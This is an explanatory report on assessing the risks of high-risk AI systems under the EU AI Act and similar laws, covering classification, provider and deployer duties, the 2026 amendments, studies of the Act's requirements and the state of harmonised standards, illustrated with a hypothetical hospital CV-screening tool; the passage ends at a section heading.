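# Risk assessment of high-risk AI systems: the methods, the legal duties and the evidence behind them

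## What must be assessed, by whom and from when?

Risk assessment of high-risk AI systems means finding out how an AI system could harm people, how likely and how serious that harm would be, and what the system's makers and users can do about it. It starts before anyone uses the system and continues while the system is in use. Lawmakers have begun to require it for AI that influences who gets a job, a loan, a university place or a welfare benefit, and for AI that a product's safety depends on. The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few practices, barely regulates most AI systems, and sets strict duties for a middle group, the high-risk systems, though most of those duties do not apply yet.

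Most of the methods are older than the law. Engineers developed risk analysis for machines and plants, human rights and data protection lawyers developed impact assessment, and product regulators developed certification. It is less clear how well these methods work for AI, which matters because a duty to assess protects people only if the assessment can find the harm. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available approaches and concludes that many remain theoretical or tied to a single field, and have not been thoroughly tested in different kinds of organisation.

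### The terms, and one invented case

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. It does not define harm, but Article 9 narrows the idea by requiring providers to look for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, which include the right not to suffer discrimination.

Nearly all the duties fall on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A company that builds a tool for its own use is both provider and deployer.

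Four kinds of assessment recur in the law and the literature:

- **Risk management** is the provider's continuous work on the system itself, from design to retirement: finding the ways it could cause harm, estimating them, reducing them and reviewing the result.
- **Impact assessment** falls mainly to the deployer, before first use, and its object is the system in one particular setting, together with the people whom that use will affect.
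- **An algorithm audit** is a structured examination of a system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria; company staff, hired firms, regulators or outside researchers can carry it out, often once the system is already in use.
- **A conformity assessment** is the provider's demonstration, before sale, that the system fulfils the legal requirements, in some cases with an independent "notified body" doing the checking.

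The AI Act requires risk management and conformity assessment for every high-risk system, and impact assessment by some deployers. It has no general requirement for independent audits of hiring tools, whereas New York City has required them for several years.

In a hypothetical case, a software vendor (the provider) sells a CV-screening tool to employers across the EU. The vendor trained the tool on past job applications and the hiring decisions that followed. A public hospital (the deployer) buys it to handle the 2,000 or so applications it receives each year for nursing and administrative posts. The tool scores each CV from 0 to 100 for its fit with the vacancy and sorts the list by score. A recruiter reads from the top and seldom reaches the bottom. A failure would not physically injure anyone, but a qualified nurse may miss an interview and never learn why.

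### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two routes to high-risk status. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the consolidated text of both, including this year's changes.

One way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through product safety law, under Article 6(1), which sets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, and that product must need a conformity assessment by an independent body before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical example. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and the sector's own rules have to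 cover the rest.

The other route is the list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential services such as benefits, credit, life and health insurance and emergency calls; law enforcement; migration and border control; and justice and elections. Only specific uses within each area count. The employment entry covers AI for recruitment or selection, "in particular" for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives CV-sorting software as its example. The hospital's tool ranks job applicants, so it falls under Annex III. Its use in a hospital doesn't affect the classification, because a program that ranks applicants is not a medical device.

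Whether a system is on the high-risk list depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A vendor cannot keep its tool off the list by calling it a "productivity assistant" in the manual while advertising in a brochure that it shortlists the best job candidates.

#### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption is open to a system that meets at least one of four conditions:

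1. it performs a narrow procedural task;
2. it improves the result of a human activity that someone has already completed;
3. it detects decision-making patterns, or departures from earlier ones, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
4. it performs a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the Annex III areas.

In recruitment, a program that converts CVs into a standard format would plausibly meet the first condition, and one that translates foreign certificates before the recruiter reads them would plausibly meet the fourth.

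A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption does not apply to it. For hiring tools, this rule matters more than the four conditions. Profiling, a term the Act borrows from EU data protection law, means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work. A score for each applicant's fit with a vacancy is hard to describe as anything else. The vendor in the running case therefore cannot use Article 6(3), even if it argues that a human recruiter makes every final decision.

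The provider makes this classification itself, without prior approval. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system in a public EU database and hand over the reasoning if an authority requests it. This leaves the first judgement to the party that gains most if the system is not classified as high-risk. The safeguard is the threat of a later check, and how well this works will depend on how often national authorities request the reasoning.

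#### The missing guidelines

The Commission had to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, with a comprehensive list of practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but it missed the deadline. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) appeared on 19 May, marked as a draft for comment. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, to use them as a benchmark. The consultation was due to close on 23 June. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended it to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. Until that version appears, a provider with a borderline system has to rely on the text of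 Article 6 and a draft that may still change.

### Who owes what

The table lists the duties most directly related to assessment, who is responsible for each, and any change the 2026 amendment made to the relevant article.

| Article | Duty | Who bears it | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management system | Provider | None |
| 10 | Quality of training, validation and test data, including examination for bias | Provider | Rule on sensitive data moved to a new Article 4a and widened |
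| 11 | Technical documentation | Provider | Simplified form now also open to "small mid-cap" companies |
| 12 | Automatic logging of events | Provider | None |
| 13 | Transparency and instructions for use | Provider | None |
| 14 | Design that allows effective human oversight | Provider (the deployer supplies the people, under Article 26) | None |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | None in the article itself |
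| 17 | Quality management system | Provider | Allowance for company size now names small mid-caps |
| 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Certain deployers | Cross-references to data protection assessments; questionnaire template |
| 43 | Conformity assessment | Provider, in some cases with a notified body | Procedure for regulated products clarified |
| 72 | Monitoring after the system is on the market | Provider | Guidance with a voluntary template replaces a binding one |

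The provider is responsible for ten of the eleven rows. For the CV-screening tool, the provider is the vendor, which must run the risk management process, examine its training data for bias, test the tool, write the documentation and instructions, and keep collecting evidence after the sale. It also carries out the conformity assessment, which for recruitment systems does not involve a notified body. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking (the sign that a product meets EU requirements) and registers the tool in the EU database.

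The hospital has fewer duties. Under Article 26, it must use the tool according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to overrule the ranking. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor how the tool works in practice and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using it and tell the vendor and the authority without undue delay. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system in decisions about them. It must also separately notify staff and their representatives if the system will be used on staff, which could happen here if employees apply for internal vacancies.

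Article 27 also requires the hospital to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The FRIA is a written account of whom the hospital's use of the tool could harm and what the hospital will do if that happens. This duty depends on who the deployer is, and only partly on what the system does. It covers bodies governed by public law, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that bought the same CV tool would not have to carry out an FRIA, even if it rejected ten times as many people. This difference is hard to justify from the applicant's perspective, because a biased score does the same damage in both places.

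If the hospital also counts as a public authority, it must register its use of the tool, and it may not use a tool that the vendor has not registered.

Under Article 25, the hospital also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case may turn out to be the most common. If the personnel department sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs instead of buying the screening tool, then on a plain reading the hospital has given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose and takes on all the duties on the left-hand side of the table. The original provider must normally help with documents, known limitations and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can easily add that condition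 to its terms of use, and the hospital would then have to assess a system it knows very little about.

### The new timetable

Nearly everything published before the summer of 2026 gives the wrong dates for these duties, and so do some later papers that rely on earlier drafts. The original Act set 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced them:

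- **2 December 2027** for high-risk systems on the Annex III list, the CV-screening tool among them;
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems under the product safety route.

Sources also give different dates for the EU's adoption of the Omnibus because they pick different steps in the process. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, the date in the regulation's official title. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline for Annex III systems.

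The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies the Act relies on. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also describes the Commission's overdue classification guidelines as a key factor in the Omnibus's fast passage, alongside lobbying by more than 110 businesses for a two-year pause.

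The postponement names only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 6 to 27. The general starting date of 2 August 2026 therefore still formally applies to Article 43 on conformity assessment and Article 49 on registration, which are in Section 5, and to Article 72 on monitoring, which is in another chapter. This drafting oddity probably has no practical effect, because all three articles apply to high-risk systems and no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies.

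#### Systems already on the market

Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the regulation's preamble, what counts is when the first unit was sold, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy in 2027 can still sell the same unchanged model in 2029 with no new obligations. Such a rule is familiar for products like lifts and X-ray machines, but its effect on software that the maker updates every few weeks will depend largely on which updates count as a significant change of design, and vendors have a reason to call their updates minor.

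As an exception, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is uncertain whether this exception applies to the hospital's tool, because national law may not treat a public hospital as a public authority, and a tool that the vendor sells to every kind of employer may not count as "intended" for authorities. If either condition is not met, and the vendor sold its first copy in time, the tool could stay outside these duties for as long as its design stays the same.

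#### What else the Omnibus changed

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly give Brussels more time. (She puts the Annex III delay at seventeen months, but it should be sixteen.) She objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus did not ease them. Whether or not they are too demanding, she is largely right that little has changed, since the wording of the core requirements on risk management, oversight and accuracy is the same. But a few of the amendments do matter for assessment.

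The most useful provision is Article 4a. To find out whether a ranking disadvantages an ethnic minority, someone needs to know or infer who belongs to it, and data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias under strict conditions: no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would suffice, access is tightly controlled, and the data is deleted once the bias is corrected. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The hospital may now use such data to run its own check on its applicants where strictly necessary, but Article 4a expressly does not oblige it to.

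The changes to the product rules mostly narrow the Act's scope. AI used only for user assistance, convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery moved from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so the requirements for AI will have to be written into machinery law. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 need not apply because a product's own safety law already protects people at least as well. Providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption for a system must still register it, but with fewer details.

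### Duties outside the EU

No other jurisdiction considered here has a scheme quite like the EU's, and the rules elsewhere have moved just as quickly.

In the United States, Congress has passed no general AI law, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, can bind those agencies by memorandum. In April 2025, OMB replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21, though Irigoyen and colleagues, writing in July 2026, still present the older one as the rule in force. M-25-21 merges the earlier categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one, "high-impact AI". Agencies must test such systems before deployment, complete an impact assessment and monitor them in use. The memorandum would cover a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs if the ranking were a principal basis for deciding who gets the job, but it would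 not cover a city or private hospital.

Colorado went further than any other US state when it passed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. The bill imposed duties on both developers and deployers of AI used in hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions, including regular impact assessments by deployers. The governor signed it while urging legislators to revise it, and in August 2025 they moved its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Because the law has been contested from the outset, the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to a Colorado employer's duties in late 2026.

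South Korea's framework law on AI took effect on 22 January 2026, well before the EU's high-risk rules. Its category of "high-impact" AI includes hiring and loan screening, and companies that offer such systems must manage risks, provide for human oversight and keep records. Its impact assessment requirement is weaker than the AI Act's, because companies need only make an effort to assess the effects on people's basic rights.

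Canada has the longest experience with mandatory assessment. Since 2019, its federal departments have had to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they automate a decision about a person. The score determines how strict the safeguards must be. The rule applies only to the federal government, so it does not cover provincial hospitals. A bill that would have imposed duties on private companies lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

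## How far do the law and its standards say what to test?

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain the core requirements for high-risk systems, but none of them sets a minimum score. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". Article 9(8) requires the provider to test against metrics and thresholds that it has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose, so the vendor of the CV-screening tool sets its own pass mark. The EU expects technical standards to supply the detail, but most are unfinished.

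### What the requirements are about

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of Articles 8 to 15 deals with the ways in which AI itself goes wrong. The eight researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, started with the smallest numbered units, such as Article 9(5)(a), and split any unit that contained several blocks of text or several verbs of obligation. Article 9(6), for example, contains one duty to test the system and another about what the tests must ensure. Where a single opening phrase introduced a list, they applied its subject and verb to each item. This gave 111 candidate requirements.

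They then removed 24 of these, leaving 87. Four of those removed came from Article 8, which tells providers to comply with the articles after it. Seven were permissions ("may"), six addressed the Commission, notified bodies or parts of the Act itself, and seven only introduced the requirements that followed them.

Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted the 87 requirements into three categories. An AI risk requirement directly addresses a risk source, such as unrepresentative training data. A process requirement obliges the provider to set up or run a procedure, and a documentation requirement obliges it to produce, keep or disclose a document. Raters could give a requirement a second label. They rated their confidence in each label as low, medium or high, which gave the label a weight of 0.33, 0.66 or 1. Each requirement went into the category with the highest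 total weight.

| Article | Requirements | AI risk | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11 Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 Logging | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13 Transparency | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| **All** | **87** | **27** | **40** | **20** |

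Only 31% of the requirements concern AI-specific risk sources. Article 9 is the Act's main provision on risk assessment, yet none of its 18 requirements specifies such a source. It requires vendors to identify the known and foreseeable risks of their tools but doesn't list those risks. Schnitzer and colleagues read this as deliberate delegation, which seems right, because a fixed list would date quickly and vendors might stop looking when they reached the end of it. But as a result, two vendors can both comply fully with Article 9 and look for quite different risks.

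#### The 40 risk sources

The raters also described, in their own words, the risk source that each AI risk requirement addressed. This produced 107 labels for 44 requirements. Of these requirements, 17 ended up in another category, although at least one rater had classed them as AI risk. Two researchers independently merged labels with the same meaning, discarded those they could not trace to the legal text, and settled their differences by discussion. The result was 40 risk sources in three clusters.

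| Cluster | Risk sources |
|---|---|
| Data and data governance (17) | Inappropriate collection process; inappropriate source; inaccurate labels; inappropriate preparation; insufficiently representative data; inappropriate quantity; unsuitability for the purpose; insufficient availability; harmful bias; incomplete data; irrelevant data; erroneous data; inappropriate statistical properties; leakage of sensitive information; misuse of it; unauthorised access to it; insufficient traceability of how the system functions |
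| Human-AI interaction (13) | Lack of transparency during operation; output that people cannot interpret; misuse; harmful model bias; inappropriate hardware; inappropriate oversight set-up; inappropriate interfaces; inappropriate monitoring options; overseers who do not understand the system; automation bias; overseers without the necessary skill; no means of intervening; no means of stopping the system |
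| Technical and cybersecurity (10) | Insufficient accuracy; lack of robustness; vulnerability to cyberattack; a source taken from Article 15(4), on resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies; bias that reinforces itself through feedback loops; attacks on confidentiality; exploitation of model flaws; model poisoning; data poisoning; adversarial input |

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A recruiter at the hospital would show it by never questioning the order of the list. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data, and model poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a ready-made component. An adversarial input is an input crafted to make the system err, such as a CV with invisible keywords.

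The researchers traced "harmful model bias" to Article 13(3), which lists what the instructions for use must contain. This is an odd place for it, since one would expect it among the technical risks. The article requires the vendor to describe, "when appropriate", how well the tool performs for particular groups of people. Article 10 requires the vendor to look for bias in its data, but the most specific rule in these articles on how the finished tool scores women, older applicants or people with foreign names is the duty to inform the buyer.

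The requirements omit some risk sources that existing catalogues of AI risk typically include. The researchers name distribution shift, emergent behaviour and model explainability. Distribution shift means that the data a system meets in use differ from the data it learned from. If nurses start to write their applications with chatbots, a tool trained on older CVs may score their style instead of their substance. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only once a system is large or complex enough, or interacts with others. These gaps are not clear-cut, since "lack of robustness" could cover distribution shift and the list does include output that people cannot interpret. Article 9 also requires providers to deal with foreseeable risks that no other article mentions, and the list's compilers stress that it is a minimum.

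#### How far to trust the count

Whether a requirement "addresses an AI-specific risk source" is a matter of judgement, so the count is only as good as the raters' agreement. A plain percentage overstates agreement, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases in which raters agreed, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa is for larger groups.

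Fleiss' kappa for the choice among the three categories was 0.69. If the raters used the categories in roughly the proportions of the final result, they would agree by chance in 36% of cases. A kappa of 0.69 would then mean that two raters agreed, on average, on about 80% of the requirements. Agreement was highest for documentation (0.73), followed by process (0.66) and AI risk (0.61). Both the 31% and the list of 40 depend on the AI risk category, for which one pair of raters reached only 0.46. By a 1977 convention, "substantial" agreement starts at 0.61, though its inventors called the dividing lines arbitrary.

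Even these figures probably overstate how reliable the classification is. The raters had practised on 21 of the 87 requirements, discussing them and revising the instructions until their agreement passed 0.61. All four work at the same institution, and none took part as a lawyer. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that such a group can show that people apply the categories consistently, but not that they apply them correctly. A lawyer might well regard the duty in Article 9(5) to eliminate or reduce risks through design as more than a process. A few such changes would not alter the overall picture, because Article 9 would still name no particular source.

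The count also uses the Act as it stood before the Digital Omnibus. Three of the 40 sources, those about sensitive information, come from a paragraph of Article 10 that the Omnibus has since moved to Article 4a, so a recount would probably give slightly lower totals.

### From requirements to checks

Even a requirement that names a risk source may not specify how to check that a system meets it. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), from public research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, tried to supply such checks in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*. They grouped the Act's obligations under eleven headings. Seven are the principles of trustworthy AI that a Commission expert group published in 2019, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They divided these into 48 smaller requirements and assigned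 them 66 verification methods, drawn from ISO standards, data protection law, an auditors' manual and the scientific literature.

The tables classify each method by target and by type. The target is one or more of the data, the model, the organisation's processes and the final product. The type is either a control or a test. A control is a check on procedures, safeguards or documents, for example that a person has been appointed to oversee the system. A test is an experiment or measurement of how the system behaves. There are 53 controls and 13 tests.

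| Requirement | Controls | Tests | What the tests examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 | – |
| Technical robustness and safety | 2 | 5 | Extreme loads, drifting data, injected faults, simulated attacks, reliability of confidence scores |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 | Encryption |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 | Explanations of single outputs, maps of the relevant input |
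| Non-discrimination and fairness | 3 | 2 | Gaps in the data, fairness metrics across protected groups |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 1 | Energy use |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 | – |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 | – |
| Risk management | 8 | 1 | Anomalies and new hazards after sale |
| Technical documentation | 4 | 1 | Performance and validation evidence |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 | – |

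One in five methods is a test, even counting the check for encryption, which hardly examines how an AI system behaves. No method has a threshold. The evaluator of the CV tool must confirm that the vendor applied "fairness metrics", but the mapping does not specify which metric or what value should cause concern. The "risk analysis" step under risk management consists of deciding whether the system is high-risk under Article 6, which is a legal classification and does not estimate the probability or severity of any harm.

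Human oversight is a more surprising gap. Schnitzer and colleagues count eight of the twelve requirements in Article 14 as concerning AI-specific risk sources, yet the mapping has no test for them. Its controls establish that a person can supervise and override the system, but not whether people actually do. The hospital could test this fairly easily by slipping some strong applications into the bottom half of a ranked list and counting how many its recruiters find.

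#### The Scania case

Buscemi and colleagues tried out their mapping on a system they are working on with the Swedish vehicle maker Scania. The system monitors data traffic between a vehicle's electronic components, separates normal operation from possible cyberattacks, and shows engineers why it flagged something. The researchers described how each method on their list would apply to this system. For the stress test, developers exposed the basic models to heavy simulated traffic. For the simulated attacks, they used synthetic data, including manipulated messages from a clock-synchronisation protocol. Engineers can override the system's decisions and relabel cases during development.

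The case is weak evidence that the mapping works. It gives no detection rate, no false alarm rate and no comparison with an assessment done without the mapping. Many entries are instructions for the future ("provide a datasheet", "maintain version control"), so it is often hard to tell what the team has done from what it should do. The choice of system is also awkward, because most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to vehicles.

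It also gives little guidance on testing a hiring tool. Under non-discrimination, the case reports that the developers balanced the different types of attack in the data, and under participation, that security experts reviewed the rules. Both are sensible engineering steps, but neither concerns anyone's right to equal treatment. The mapping is a useful checklist, but somebody still needs to try it on a system that ranks people.

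### What "sufficiently representative" could mean

Article 10(3) requires training, validation and test data to be "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose. Before anyone can test the CV tool's data against this requirement, someone has to decide which population the data should represent, which groups within it matter, how to measure the match, and how close a match is enough.

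Suppose the vendor trained the tool on 100,000 past applications for nursing posts, and 6,000 of these (6%) came from nurses who trained abroad. One simple measure divides this share by the group's share in the reference population, so that a value of 1 means a perfect match. With invented but plausible figures, the vendor could get any of these results:

| Reference population | Share trained abroad | Ratio | At a threshold of 0.5 | At a threshold of 0.8 |
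|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing applicants of all the vendor's customers | 7% | 0.86 | Pass | Pass |
| Nurses on the national register | 10% | 0.60 | Pass | Fail |
| Nursing applicants at this hospital | 18% | 0.33 | Fail | Fail |

The data are the same in every row. Article 10(4) gives some guidance by requiring data to reflect the geographical and functional setting in which the provider intends the system to be used. But the vendor sells its tool across the EU, to employers whose applicants differ, and it will prefer the population in the first row. The population in the last row would serve the hospital's patients and applicants better.

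Choosing which groups to test is no easier. The law prohibits discrimination by sex, age, disability and ethnic origin, among other grounds. Place of training is not one of these grounds, though it often goes together with ethnic origin. Combinations also matter, because a data set can contain enough men and enough people over 50 but very few men over 50 who trained abroad. Two sexes, five age bands and six regions of origin already make 60 groups, some of them very small.

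A ratio of shares may also be the wrong measure. The model may learn well from 6,000 foreign-trained nurses, whereas 18% of a data set of 1,000 would be only 180 people. It makes more sense to measure how often the tool errs for each group. Suppose experienced recruiters mark the strong candidates in a test set, and the tool places 12% of the strong home-trained nurses in the bottom half of the list but 21% of the strong foreign-trained ones. If the test set contains 2,000 strong home-trained nurses and 200 strong foreign-trained ones, the gap of 9 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15 points. A vendor that has decided to tolerate a gap of 5 points cannot tell from this test whether its tool passes. It needs more foreign-trained nurses in the test set, so a usable rule would also have to set a minimum sample size.

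The vendor cannot tell from any of this whether the old hiring decisions were fair. Even if a data set matches the applicant population exactly, the tool can still learn from it that employers used to reject foreign-trained nurses. Unfair past decisions are a separate source of risk, which the Act deals with under bias.

Some of these choices are statistical, such as the sample size needed for a given precision. Choosing the reference population and the tolerable gap is largely a question of fairness between people. The Act leaves both kinds of choice to the provider unless a standard settles them.

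### Harmonised standards

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, as EU product law has done since 1985. The European Commission describes the procedure in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard from the recognised European bodies, which for high-risk AI are CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee JTC 21, set up in June 2021, drafts the text with experts appointed by national standards bodies. The public can comment on the finished draft, and the national members normally take a final vote. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

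Citation gives a standard a legal effect called the presumption of conformity. If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow one must show by other means that its solution satisfies the Act. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers for the view that the extra cost and paperwork usually lead companies to choose the standard. For some biometric systems, the availability of standards also affects which conformity assessment procedure the provider may use.

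#### Two missed deadlines and one finished standard

The European Commission first requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date. A revised request in June 2025 moved the deadline to August 2025. They missed that too, which contributed to the postponement of the high-risk duties.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reported that the bodies could now publish standards without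 the usual final vote. Skipping the vote saves months but removes one of the points at which national members can stop a text.

A year later, on 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had cited the first of the requested standards, EN 18286:2026, in the Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, meaning their documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their systems. The other requested standards were still in development in late October.

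One of these is prEN 18228 on risk management ("pr" marks a draft), which is meant to give providers a method for meeting Article 9. Buscemi and colleagues expect it and EN 18286 to become the main basis for conformity checks. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) notes that confidentiality rules apply to all ongoing projects and that readers who want details must ask their national standards body, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether prEN 18228 will specify what the vendor of the CV tool should look for.

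If the vendor of the CV tool follows EN 18286, the finished standard, it can rely on a presumption that its internal procedures are in order. That presumption does not cover whether its data are representative, its scores accurate or its risk analysis complete.

The drafts have had problems besides lateness. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of them in February 2025, and the European Commission reports that the main faults concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fit together. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. If the Commission applied this strictly, the standards would have to define "sufficiently representative"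 through something like the table above, with most of the blanks filled in. The committee may see its task differently, since its chair told Euronews (2025) that the standards focus on process, not outcomes.

The Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act if the remaining standards fail its review. It had no plans to do so when it replied to the Ombudsman, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

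#### What the international standards leave out

Many companies already work with two international standards from 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its use of AI. Companies can obtain certification to this standard. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management and adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard.

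Neither gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in how they define risk and in the purpose of the management system. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and in practice these are usually the organisation's own. The Act is concerned with harm to other people. If the CV tool wrongly ranks a few dozen good applications too low each year, the hospital may never notice and the vendor may lose nothing, so a company that looks only at its own objectives could rate the risk as low. Under Article 9, it is a risk to the applicants' fundamental rights whether or not the vendor loses a contract. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to consider the consequences of their AI for individuals and society, but it leaves them to decide what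 is acceptable.

It also lacks verification procedures for the Act's specific requirements, as Buscemi and colleagues point out. No standard can determine whether a system is high-risk, because that depends on the Act alone. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so it contains nothing that a provider could pass or fail. An ISO certificate shows the hospital that a vendor is organised, but not how the vendor's tool treats foreign-trained nurses.

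### Who should decide questions about rights?

If a standard ever defines "sufficiently representative" or a tolerable gap in error rates, a committee of a private organisation will have drafted the definition. Many lawyers and civil society groups object to that. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Berendt and colleagues agree, and quote a much-cited remark by the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius that "standardisation is arguably where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur".

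Their argument is about accountability. Elected legislators required data to be representative, but they will not vote on what "representative" means. Neither Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. They can formally object after the Commission has cited it, but the Commission, which approved the standard in the first place, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

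The usual reply is that legislation cannot specify technical detail, because testing methods change faster than Parliament can amend a law and lawmakers do not know how to measure resistance to data poisoning. Schnitzer and colleagues attribute the low share of AI-specific requirements to the normal division of labour in EU product law, which leaves technical detail to standards. The European Commission adds that writing the standards requires people with industrial experience, and that companies are their main users.

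This argument is convincing for data poisoning or the format of logs, but much weaker for the reference population or the tolerable gap in the hospital's case. Knowledge of machine learning helps to predict how limiting the gap to 5 points would affect accuracy, but not to decide whether foreign-trained nurses should have to accept a gap of that size. Legislators could settle such questions without writing a technical manual, for instance by stating which groups a provider must examine and leaving the statistics to a standard. The Act does not do this, so the standards committee has to decide.

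#### Who sits on the committee

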